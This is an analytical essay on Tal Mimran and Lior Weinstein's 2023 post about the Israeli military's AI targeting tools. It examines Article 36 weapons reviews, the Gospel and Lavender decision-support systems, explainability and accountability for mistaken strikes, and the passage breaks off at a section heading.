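# Tal Mimran and Lior Weinstein's 2023 article on the Israeli military's use of AI in targeting

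## What the IDF announced and what the post says

*The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* is a legal commentary of about 1,300 words by Tal Mimran and Lior Weinstein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It appeared on 1 March 2023 on Articles of War, the blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point. In the weeks before, several senior officers of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had told the press that the IDF uses artificial intelligence to help choose what it attacks. Mimran and Weinstein call these declarations "premature" and want "more prudence" from armies that deploy such tools. Above all, they want a legal review before a weapon or military tool goes into use, to check whether using it would break international law.

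Mimran and Weinstein first speculate about why the IDF spoke up when it did. Excitement over ChatGPT may have played a part, and a show of technical superiority helps to deter enemies. They then discuss the law, chiefly Article 36, a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. It does not bind Israel, so they look for other grounds on which Israel ought to carry out a review. Turning to the IDF's tools, they briefly ask how anyone can trust a system that cannot explain its conclusions, who is responsible for a strike that harms civilians, why the IDF relies on private companies, and whether the tools are used against Iran or in the West Bank. They add that Israel's admission invites others to use AI against it. They end by praising the IDF because it seems to keep a human in the loop, so that a person must approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it, and they think other armies should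 follow the example.

Mimran was then an adjunct lecturer at the Hebrew University and at Zefat Academic College, and research director of the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Research Center. According to his profile at Tachlith, an Israeli policy institute, he had represented Israel before UN human rights bodies as a Ministry of Justice lawyer and had advised the chief of the IDF's southern command while on reserve duty. He had also already written about legal review with Yuval Shany, his former doctoral supervisor. Sapir College lists their 2022 chapter on privacy in the review of technologies with both civilian and military uses.

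Weinstein was a master's student in international law and a researcher at Tachlith. He and Mimran often wrote together, including on the International Court of Justice in November 2022 and on the scandal around NSO, the Israeli spyware company, in June 2023. Their interest in spyware probably explains why a post about targeting software also discusses spyware exports. The post is on a West Point website, but this gives it no official standing, since Weinstein's author page there carries a notice that authorship implies no affiliation with the academy.

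### The announcements

The IDF presented its first strategy for data and AI at Tel Aviv University's AI Week in 2022. A senior officer told C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, that a new central AI department would carry out the strategy across all branches of the military. The IDF had produced an unclassified version so that it could discuss the plan with industry, academics and foreign partners. The officer also said that the IDF always aims for low collateral damage and needs advanced algorithms to hold that constant while "doing a lot more".

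In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals its artificial intelligence war data 'factory'*, Brigadier General Aviad Dagan, head of the IDF's Digital Transformation Administration, gave an example. Sensors detect an enemy. The system evaluates who the enemy is, checks which Israeli forces are in range, compares how much fuel the drones and other units have left, and quickly dispatches the best targeting order. No person appears in this example. The officer who spoke to C4ISRNET said "we always have a person supervising", but limited that assurance to the present and declined to speculate about the future.

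The new department centralised AI only inside the army. In *Embracing the Organized Mess*, a study of Israeli defence AI, Dolinko and Antebi (2023) found that as of May 2023 no single Israeli body was responsible for overseeing the field.

In November 2022 the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that AI let the Intelligence Directorate produce as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, according to JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'*. On 23 February 2023, six days before the post appeared, the Israel Ministry of Defense announced a new directorate for AI, robotics and autonomous technology. The most detailed disclosure that month came from the commander of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, who spoke at the 2023 AI Week in Tel Aviv. The press could identify him only as Colonel Yoav.

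### The system Colonel Yoav described

Yoav described a tool for finding people. Its steps, as he listed them in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, go roughly like this:

1. Unit 8200 starts from a group of known suspects. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* has him calling them "previously incriminated people".
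2. The software works out each suspect's close circle of personal connections.
3. It calculates "relevant features" for the people it is examining. Yoav did not say which features.
4. It ranks the results, and a threshold decides how far down the ranking a person still counts as a hit.
5. Intelligence officers give feedback on the output, and the unit uses it to improve the algorithm.

After that the unit uses classified digital platforms to locate the targets.

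The list's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In an invented example, the circle around the known suspects holds 10,000 people, of whom 200 are militants. A threshold that catches 90 per cent of the militants and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else produces a list of 180 militants and 196 others, so more than half the list is wrong. A stricter threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more militants. No threshold removes this trade-off, and people choose the threshold before any name reaches an analyst. The feedback step helps only as far as the officers' judgement is right, because the algorithm learns what officers accept, which may differ from who is a militant.

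Yoav's figures concern Operation Guardian of the Walls, Israel's May 2021 campaign against Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza. He said that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" in about ten days and that his unit updated its systems 150 times in the same period. The tool had helped the IDF target at least one commander in Hamas's missile squads and one in its anti-tank missile units.

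The accounts of the talk agree on the figure of 200 but differ on nearly everything around it. Israel Defense says the system does in seconds what once took weeks and hundreds of investigators. Ynet says "hundreds of hours" instead of weeks. The Jerusalem Post quotes Yoav as saying that "there were times when this took us almost a year", apparently about the work of producing targets as a whole. The accounts also disagree, less obviously, about what the tool does. According to Ynet, it picked out the leaders of rocket units from a large pool of *known* militants. The steps quoted in The Jerusalem Post start with known suspects and move to the people around them. The difference matters a lot for civilians, because a mistake in this second kind of search can make a suspect's cousin a target, whereas a mistake in the search Ynet describes gives a militant the wrong rank. Yoav's own words about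 the "close circle" fit the second description better.

The figures in these reports measure output and speed. None of the reports gives an error rate, the number of the 200 targets that the IDF attacked, or the number of civilians who died in those attacks.

A video of the talk surfaced in 2024, and Davies and McKernan, in *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI*, compared it with the IDF's recent statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". In the video Yoav speaks of "data science magic powder" that helps to identify Hamas targets. The two statements can be reconciled if the software only suggests targets and "identifies" refers only to a person's decision, but that is a strained reading of the word.

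### How little the post describes

Almost none of this is in the post. Mimran and Weinstein name no system, officer or operation, and give no figures for targets. They base their argument on only a few factual claims about the IDF. They write that it uses AI to assist its offensive decisions, "for example to determine if a target is a military or a civilian one", and mention defensive tools that warn forces of rocket or missile fire and others that help guard the border. They add that AI tools produced some of the targets the IDF attacked, and that the IDF relies on private military companies.

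Mimran and Weinstein rely on what they call "a thorough interview in Hebrew" for the offensive use. They name neither the outlet nor the officer, so it is unclear which interview they meant. They may also have had Yoav's talk in mind. Their remark that AI can calculate in a few seconds what takes humans weeks closely resembles Israel Defense's account of the talk, but the comparison is common, so the resemblance is only weak evidence.

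Mimran and Weinstein write that the IDF seems to be engaged in "trial and error in the battlefield", a serious charge, but offer nothing to support it. Yoav had already supplied evidence they could have used. He told his audience that in wartime "our platforms go crazy with a lot of edge cases", and 150 updates in ten days comes to fifteen a day. Some of those updates may have been routine, but a force that changes its targeting software that often in the middle of a campaign is at least learning as it fights.

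Mimran's later articles do use the figures, but get them wrong. Israel Defense had written that Yoav's system joined earlier ones such as the Alchemist and the Gospel, so it is a separate tool. The Gospel, which became notorious in the war that began in October 2023, mainly recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Yet *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), which Mimran wrote with Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco, introduces Yoav's tool in its paragraph on the Gospel and moves the 200 targets from 2021 to the later war. Two months later, *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), by Mimran and Dahan, put the 200 back in 2021 but credited them to the Gospel. Readers who start from these articles will think that Yoav's tool searched for places, when it searched for people. It seems closer in function to Lavender, the IDF database that reportedly marks individuals as suspected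 militants, though none of the reports on his talk names the tool.

### Software that recommends and weapons that fire

All the offensive tools discussed here are decision-support systems, software that analyses data and makes recommendations, such as possible targets, to people who then decide. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects a target and attacks it without a further human decision. Mimran, Pacholska and colleagues count only two of the Israeli systems they discuss as autonomous weapons, the missile defences Iron Dome and David's Sling. They write that the Gospel is neither a weapon nor a decision-making system, because a commander may disregard its recommendations.

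Under this sorting, the machines that can fire by themselves shoot down rockets, while the software that helps pick out people and buildings for attack falls outside the main international talks on autonomous weapons, which deal only with weapon systems. The sorting also makes legality depend on human approval. Mimran (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, argues that no legal justification exists for a system that targets people or objects with no human involved, because the law judges an attack by what a reasonable military commander would do, and a commander is a human being. If the person who approves a recommendation adds nothing to it, the distinction between the two kinds of system is only formal.

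The commander's decision must satisfy three rules of the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which sets international rules for how states and armed groups may fight.

- **Distinction** requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military targets at all times. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military targets, or at civilians while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.
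- **Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions** oblige those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also take constant care to spare civilians.

Mimran and Weinstein describe one offensive use of AI, judging whether a target is military or civilian, which is what the principle of distinction requires. A wrong entry on a ranked list could lead to a breach of that principle if nobody catches it. Human Rights Watch (2024) later warned of this danger in Gaza, where it found that four Israeli military digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. Speed matters for the duty to take precautions, because a list that takes seconds to make can still take days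 to verify. Yoav doesn't address proportionality. His system ranked people by their connections and features, and none of the steps he listed was an estimate of who else would be in the house when the missile arrived. Someone else had to estimate that for each of the 200 targets the IDF chose to strike.

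## Must Israel review its AI tools before using them?

Mimran and Weinstein's main legal argument runs as follows:

1. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, obliges its parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare.
2. The IDF's AI tools are a new means of warfare.
3. Israel never joined the Protocol, but it did join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 interpretation of the Covenant's right to life, calls for reviews of this kind. (The matching number is a coincidence.)
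4. So Israel should review the tools.

The first premise is sound. Article 36 covers anything new that a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts for fighting. The state must determine whether international law would forbid using it "in some or all circumstances", considering every rule that binds the state, not only the law of armed conflict. The second and third premises need more support than the post gives them, and the third is weaker.

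### Is targeting software a means of warfare?

Mimran and Weinstein simply assert that the software Colonel Yoav described is a means of warfare, and rely on comparisons with cyber-attacks. They write that a cyber-attack that disables air defences so that aircraft can bomb is a means of warfare and would merit a review. They also mention Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Neither comparison helps much, because in both cases the code itself acts on the enemy's equipment, whereas the software Yoav described harms nobody until an officer acts on its output. A radar or a spy plane would have been a better comparison.

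The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, collects the definitions that lawyers generally use. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. Many states count the whole weapon system as a weapon, including any sensor or software integral to it. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way a force uses its weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms.

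Buchan treats all of Israel's Iron Dome as a weapon system because an unbroken chain leads from spotting a rocket to shooting it down. The Gospel and Lavender have a person in the middle of the chain, but he still counts both as means of warfare because they help people find enemy forces and structures to attack. He doesn't think the human decision at the end changes this. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

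That boundary is less firm than it looks, since a terrain map can also be used to plan a strike. Whether software needs review seems to depend on what the military uses it for. By that test, Yoav's tool clearly needs review, because its purpose was to produce targets. The rocket alerts and border-monitoring tools in the post are harder cases. Mimran and Weinstein treat everything "described in the interviews" as a new means of warfare, but rocket alerts add nothing to the IDF's ability to attack.

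In February 2024 Mimran, Pacholska and colleagues argued the case more fully but defined means of warfare more loosely, to include any equipment, systems and platforms that militaries use to facilitate their operations. They gave the example of a surveillance system that can collect information about potential targets. This definition easily covers the Gospel, but it also covers a fuel lorry. Two months later Mimran and Dahan extended the list to Lavender, to Fire Factory, which calculates ammunition needs and allocates targets, and to Fire Weaver, which picks the best-placed unit to shoot at a target. Buchan's narrower definition covers most of these systems but not the lorry, so the second premise is strongest under his definition. Some who favour reviews avoid the question of whether such systems are means of warfare. Buchan notes that the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska concluded that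 decision-support systems are at least *methods* of warfare, which is enough to bring them under Article 36.

Mimran and Weinstein offer the United States as a model of a country that carries out reviews without being a party to the Protocol. According to Buchan, however, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not means or methods more generally. He quotes a US Army definition that limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly cause injury or damage. Software that gives an analyst a name does not directly cause either, so Israel could follow American practice exactly and still leave the Gospel unreviewed.

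### What binds a state outside the Protocol

A rule of customary international law could require Israel to conduct reviews, but the evidence for one is thin. Such rules bind states because states generally follow them and believe the law requires them to. Over 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. He gives particular weight to states outside the treaty, since a party that conducts reviews may only be keeping its treaty promise. Only two non-parties, the United States and Israel, are known to conduct them. The United States calls its reviews a matter of policy and expressly denies that Article 36 reflects custom. Israel praises reviews but does not call them an obligation.

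Mimran and Weinstein rely instead on General Comment 36, which they say "invites" preventive measures, including legal reviews for new weapons. The comment itself is firmer than that. In it, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that states must "always consider" how the weapons, means and methods they study, develop, acquire or adopt affect the right to life. This closely follows the language of Article 36, which a note to the sentence cites. But the comment is also vaguer than their summary, because "consider" could mean much less than a formal review. The Committee came closer to demanding a review for autonomous weapons, a class that does not include the IDF's targeting software. It thinks states should not develop or operate such weapons until they have established that their use is lawful.

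The comment is also not binding. When the Committee circulated a draft, the United States objected that it would create new treaty obligations, which each state must be free to accept or refuse. IALANA (2019), an association of lawyers who oppose nuclear weapons, replied that the objection had little weight, because Article 40(4) of the Covenant authorises the Committee to issue general comments and it has long done so. But the Committee's authority to publish an interpretation does not oblige states to accept it, even if a state would need good reasons to ignore the body that the Covenant itself set up.

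Israel disputes two further steps. The Committee holds that the right to life applies in armed conflict, and that it protects people abroad if a state's military activities affect their lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Israel has long said that the Covenant does not apply outside its own territory, but the International Court of Justice rejected that position in its 2004 opinion on the wall in the West Bank. Israel is also hesitant about applying human rights law alongside the law of armed conflict. Yoav's tool searched for people in Gaza during a war, so Israel would object on both grounds. Even for a government that accepts both steps, the Covenant adds little to the test for an individual strike, because the Committee generally regards lethal force that complies with the law of armed conflict as not arbitrary.

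Mimran and Weinstein leave out the Committee's statement in the comment that states should in general disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify military targets. That statement is in tension with the post's complaint that the IDF's declarations were premature.

By February 2024, Mimran, Pacholska and colleagues had conceded most of this. They call the customary status of Article 36 "doubtful", describe General Comment 36 as a suggested interpretation that is not binding in itself and drew some controversy, and acknowledge that Israel and the United States are hesitant about human rights law. They conclude that Israel's tools invite "some form of a mechanism" for review. This is sensible advice, but much weaker than the post's statement that the tools "require a legal review under Article 36".

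Mimran and Weinstein mention a better argument only in passing, that a state bound by limits on how it fights should check beforehand that new tools won't exceed them. Buchan gives this idea a firm legal basis in Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which Israel has joined. In that article, states promise "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. Buchan reasons that a state can't keep this promise if it sends tools into battle without knowing whether they can comply with the law, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took the same view in 2019. The resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it applies just before a tool enters service rather than from the first study, and covers only the law of armed conflict.

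Israel could answer that Common Article 1 lets it choose how to comply, and that legal advisers already check its targets. This answer has some merit, but a lawyer checking a target sees only that target's file. If a third of the names on a ranked list are wrong, nobody can discover that from one file, so someone has to examine the tool itself.

### The reviews Israel already describes

On 13 April 2016, Yaron, Israel's deputy representative to the Conference on Disarmament, told a United Nations meeting of experts in Geneva that binding IDF directives require a legal review of the weapons it develops or buys (*Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2016). Seven years later, Mimran and Weinstein wrote "Should Israel decide to conduct a review", as though Israel had no practice of doing so.

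A lawyer from the Military Advocate General's Corps, the IDF's legal branch, conducts the review and consults operational, technological, health and other experts. The lawyer considers the planned uses and the normal circumstances of use, but need not foresee unusual misuse. The review focuses on three questions:

- Can forces use the weapon discriminately, so that they can direct it at military targets?
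- Is it calculated to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
- Does it belong to a category that a treaty binding Israel, or customary law, specifically prohibits or restricts?

The review must take place before a weapon project is formally approved, and in practice the IDF consults the lawyer earlier. The lawyer may accompany the team throughout a complex project. If a weapon is lawful only under certain restrictions, the reviewer must have them written into the directives that govern its use. Yaron added that although Article 36 does not bind Israel, it regards legal reviews as "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare.

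In a winter 2026 article in the journal JUSTICE, Mimran goes further than the post and wrongly states that the United States, "unlike Israel", has used review procedures without being a party to the Protocol. The footnote cites a 2002 article, published fourteen years before Yaron's statement. Mimran may have meant only that Israel does not review its AI tools, but the sentence is about review procedures in general. Buchan, writing in the same year as Mimran, cites Yaron and names Israel as one of the two non-parties known to conduct reviews.

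Yaron's statement is still a government's description of its own conduct. States usually keep their reviews secret, and Buchan notes that this has made some people doubt whether states carry them out rigorously, or at all.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the directives cover the tools in the post. Yaron spoke of "weapons and weapon systems". She also mentioned "means of warfare", but she may have meant only weapons, as lawyers often did in the past. Her three questions suit a shell or a missile, but it makes little sense to ask whether a database causes unnecessary suffering.

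In a later submission for the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report that gathers governments' views, Israel wrote that states should take steps "such as legal reviews" to ensure that they use "military AI capabilities" lawfully. The term "military AI capabilities" comes from the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which Israel has endorsed. In a commentary on the declaration, which Steene helped to develop, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that the term includes decision-support systems and even payroll software. They add that the declaration is not legally binding and that legal reviews are only one example of an appropriate step, as is training. So Israel has accepted in principle that reviews are a suitable check on tools like the Gospel, without promising to carry any out.

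*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026), the IDF's defence of the Gospel and Lavender, describes the rules for analysts, the approvals a target needs and the assessment of expected civilian harm before each strike. It does not mention a legal review of either tool before the IDF introduced it. A secret review may exist. But the IDF wrote this account to rebut claims that it uses the tools unlawfully, and a completed review would have been an obvious point to include, so the omission is weak evidence that none was completed.

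### Fifteen updates a day

If the IDF had reviewed Yoav's tool before the May 2021 campaign, would any of the 150 updates his unit then made, about fifteen a day, have required another review?

Article 36 applies only to what is "new", and Buchan argues that an existing tool becomes new again when it changes materially. He says software that passively defends a country's own networks needs a fresh review if programmers modify it to pursue intruders into the attackers' networks, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers make it lighter to save fuel. Others would review more often. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, and Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability.

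Yoav didn't say what the updates changed, so the ones below are invented.

| Update | Effect | New under Buchan's test? |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for a server that crashes under load | The tool runs more reliably | No |
| A small adjustment after officers' feedback | Some names move up or down the list | Probably not |
| A lower threshold for counting someone as a hit | More people appear on the list, and more of them wrongly | Arguable |
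| Phone location data as a new source | The grounds for suspecting someone change | Probably |
| Output that goes straight to an armed drone | The tool becomes part of a weapon system | Yes |

Changing the threshold is the difficult case. In the invented example from the previous section, with 200 militants among 10,000 people, the threshold produced a list of 180 militants and 196 others. A looser threshold might catch 95 per cent of the militants and wrongly flag 5 per cent of everyone else. The list would then hold 190 militants and 490 others, and the share of wrong names would rise from about half to nearly three quarters. A programmer can make this change by editing one number. The tool's function stays the same, which suggests that no review is needed, but the change adds far more danger to civilians than many changes of function would. A sensible reading of "material" would include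 such a change.

If only one update in fifty was material, the unit would have needed three new reviews in ten days of fighting. Yoav's figure may cover several systems, since The Jerusalem Post quotes him on updates to "our systems" while Israel Defense writes of one system. Small changes can also be material together even if none is material alone. The Political Declaration handles this better than Buchan's test, because it asks states to monitor AI that updates continuously and ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The first review could set limits, for instance on the error rate and the permitted sources of data, and only an update that crossed a limit would go back to the lawyers.

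### What a review could find

Mimran and Dahan sketched a review of the IDF's tools in April 2024, in three stages. They first looked for a specific ban on military AI and found none. They then considered general prohibitions and concluded that tools such as the Gospel and Fire Factory do not directly breach any of them, because they "merely support decision-making processes". Last, they turned to the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of armed conflict that applies "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties do not cover a case. They did not say whether the tools satisfy it. Buchan doubts that the clause is a separate test and treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules.

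The second stage's reasoning would clear every decision-support system, however bad its recommendations, because supporting a decision is enough to pass. Mimran and Weinstein wanted a review to check whether the tools are indiscriminate by nature or cause disproportionate harm, but on this reasoning the answer would always be no. The reasoning also fits badly with the claim that the tools need a review. The tools count as means of warfare because their recommendations shape attacks, so it would be odd for a reviewer to ignore those recommendations just because a person acts on them.

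Israel's 2024 remarks to the UN on autonomous weapons suggest that its reviewers might take a narrow view. Israel warned against confusing rules that depend on context with the question of whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, and it denied that predictability and reliability are themselves rules of the law of armed conflict. A ranked list of suspects can always be put to some lawful use, so it would pass a review that asked only whether it was unlawful in itself.

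But Article 36 also covers use that would be unlawful only in *some* circumstances, and here a review of targeting software could be useful. Buchan thinks reviewers should attach conditions and guidance for commanders. His example is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspects to their homes, a purpose that plainly puts families and neighbours at risk. He thinks reviewers should warn commanders of that risk, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and make commanders consider waiting until fewer civilians are near or using a less destructive munition. If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers that an AI system is predictable and secure, he would allow the reviewers to set stricter limits, such as defensive use only, or refuse to approve it. The procedure Yaron described also allows conditions, since its reviewers can have restrictions written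 into operational directives.

Mimran and Dahan also proposed conditions, separately from their three stages. They want a second authority to approve each recommendation, and legal advisers and other experts to examine it, without exceptions. In his 2026 article, Mimran adds that reviewers should look for bias before and after deployment, and that systems should give explanations people can understand. He says a review might find that AI helps commanders obey the law. There are still no common standards for such reviews, and in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks states to start developing good practices.

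A useful review of a tool like Yoav's would probably begin with the threshold. It could require the unit to check a sample of the list against independent intelligence, set a maximum share of wrong names, and suspend the tool whenever the share exceeded that maximum. The IDF already forbids its analysts to identify a target based only on the Gospel or Lavender, but it has published no limit on how often either may be wrong.

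## Can a commander trust and answer for an AI recommendation?

A legal review judges a tool as a whole, but an officer has to decide whether to believe each recommendation. In their Articles of War post, Mimran and Weinstein doubt that anyone can justify trusting lives to a tool whose conclusions nobody understands, and they ask, without answering, who is responsible when its mistakes kill civilians. Their praise for keeping a human in the loop depends on both points. An officer's approval makes a strike safer only if the officer can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and it is hardly fair to blame an officer who can't.

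### Explaining the model and checking the target

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system reached a given output. An explanation would show which data raised a score, and by how much. This is different from evidence about the target, such as an intercepted call or a photograph, and an officer can have either without the other. For example, a tool might flag a house for no reason anyone can discover, and an analyst might then find a recording of a rocket crew taking orders there that morning. The house is a military target even though no one can explain why the tool flagged it. In another case, an officer might learn that a man got a high score because he changed phones twice and shares a chat group with two militants. That fully explains the score, but it is poor evidence that he fights for Hamas.

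So the post's argument is too strong. Even if nobody can explain how a tool reached its conclusion, an officer can reasonably act on it after checking it independently or, with less confidence, if the tool has a good record in similar conditions. The law also does not expressly require explainability, as Klaudia Klonowska notes in *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza*, her June 2024 Lieber Institute survey of expert responses to the reports from Gaza.

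The IDF's reply relies on independent checking. Mimran and Dahan report its position that the Gospel gives the intelligence researcher the information behind its recommendation in an accessible and understandable form. In a longer statement, the IDF adds that the analyst examines the basis and validity of each suggestion, using the underlying sources and any other relevant information. If analysts do this, it largely answers the worry about a single building.

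Letting an analyst check the sources doesn't help as much with errors in the underlying data. If the military's records attach a phone to the wrong man, the tool will flag him, and an analyst who opens the sources will find the same mistake. One intelligence officer told the journalist Yuval Abraham, for *Lavender* (2024), that Palestinians change phones constantly in wartime and that no automatic method of matching numbers to people is fully reliable. An analyst may also see only the evidence in favour of a recommendation, and miss a report that the militants left the building last month unless somebody looks for it.

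If a tool keeps wrongly flagging ambulance drivers as targets, people can reject each case on the evidence, but they can't prevent the error from recurring unless they know what in the model causes it. Mimran and Dahan similarly argue that opaque systems hinder investigations and make repeated mistakes harder to prevent. By 2026 Mimran had settled on a workable middle standard, under which commanders should know which data a system uses, how it weights them and where it is vulnerable.

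The reply also covers only the Gospel, which mainly recommends buildings as targets. In a February 2024 Articles of War article, Mimran, Pacholska and colleagues were especially doubtful about the explainability of algorithms that generate *human* targets. The IDF offers no comparable account of how an analyst using Lavender sees the grounds for suspecting someone. It avoids the question by saying that Lavender is a database.

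### Who answers for a mistaken strike

The analyst is the first person who could stop a mistake. Under the IDF's rules, an analyst always identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An analyst who invents evidence or ignores an obvious error is at fault. But if superiors told analysts to accept a list without checking the evidence behind it, those superiors bear most of the blame.

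Mimran and Dahan say that the military commander bears the responsibility as the ultimate decision-maker, an answer the 2023 post did not give. This matches the IDF's own rules, under which only operational commanders approve strikes. Mimran and Dahan do not suggest criminal liability for the tools' designers, but they do want designers to understand a system's limits and operators to receive technical, ethical and legal training.

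It is a clear answer, but it may leave nobody liable. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF points out that the law assesses proportionality on the information commanders had before a strike, not on the results. The law treats mistakes about who the target is similarly. War crimes law is aimed mainly at people who attack civilians intentionally, so a commander who reasonably believed a false file has probably committed no crime, and the more convincing the tool's mistake, the stronger the defence.

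Developers make choices that a commander can't see in a file. Klonowska, who calls these developers "invisible engineers", says they decide whose data to label "Hamas operative" when training a system and whether 90 per cent accuracy is good enough. The labelling decision is a strong reason to look at developers. A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not regard as militants. A model trained on civil defence workers will tend to flag more people like them. Mimran and Dahan are probably right that an honest mistake like this should not be a crime. But their reason is that someone else makes the final decision, which would also excuse an engineer who knowingly hid a high error rate.

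The usual list of people who might be responsible omits the senior officer who approved the system in Klonowska's second example. According to Abraham, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were accurate. Whoever gave that approval accepted the error rate for every later strike. If Abraham's account is accurate, this officer has more to answer for than the commander of any single attack, who inherited the decision, or the engineers, who didn't make it.

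That leaves Israel itself, which is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, so a victim's claim doesn't depend on identifying the individual at fault. But Israel must still have breached the law, and a reasonable mistake may not be a breach. Proving a breach takes an investigation, which an opaque tool makes harder.

Mimran, Pacholska and colleagues write that accountability for battlefield mistakes is "virtually nonexistent" with or without advanced technology. They have a point, since AI did not create this gap. But their remark also weakens the 2023 post, in which Mimran and Weinstein valued the human in the loop because a human can be held accountable.

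### What officers said about Lavender

The post's praise faced its hardest test thirteen months later, when the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Abraham's report on 3 April 2024. The report was based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They described Lavender as a system that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched Gaza's population for people who shared them. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

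The officers said that, once the army had approved the lists, they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had marked someone. One source spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. The army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. It sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or people who had been given a militant's old phone.

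These are allegations, and Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, noted that Fortune could not verify them. As an illustration, the arithmetic looks like this:

- At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. One officer working eight hours a day would finish in 26 days.
- A 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

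The second figure is not a count of deaths, because the report does not say that the IDF attacked everyone on the list. It is also imprecise. If the sample held 300 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. The rate would also change with the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in civil defence workers and police. Sylvia (2025) argues that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, even with a good system.

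Checking the target's sex can catch only one kind of error, a woman on the list. It would miss a male shopkeeper who has a militant's old phone. A person still approved every name, so the procedure the officers described had a human in the loop. The post praised that arrangement, but a 20-second check is enough to satisfy it.

Some of the officers defended the method. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious, because angry and exhausted people make mistakes too, and nobody has published an error rate for human analysts in the same weeks. But it only supports using the machine's scores and doesn't justify skipping the check. Another source said that junior militants did not justify the time and manpower. Checking them properly would perhaps have taken less of both than that suggests. Israel's targeting directorate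 has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Two hundred analysts working eight-hour days could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in just over three weeks. An hour is 180 times as long as 20 seconds, though the analysts had other work and even an hour might not have been enough.

### The IDF's denial

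The Guardian received the officers' accounts before publication. In its reply to the newspaper, the IDF denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

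Because of the word "confirmed", the denial is consistent with a list of 37,000 *unconfirmed* suspects. UPI (2024) was unsure what distinction the IDF's spokesman was drawing, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which makes a database of presumed members in effect a list of potential targets. The denial of prediction is also hard to reconcile with what Colonel Yoav had said in public about an earlier tool. In the video that Davies and McKernan examined, he imagines a group of terrorists, only some of whom his unit knows, and says that data science lets the unit "find the rest of them".

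The IDF's account of the checks mostly describes what its directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be true if officers departed from the rules, or if someone senior relaxed them in practice. Klonowska observed in June 2024 that the IDF had not disclosed how long its review of a target takes. The IDF's longer statement, which it last updated in October 2026, still gives no time.

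### The target room

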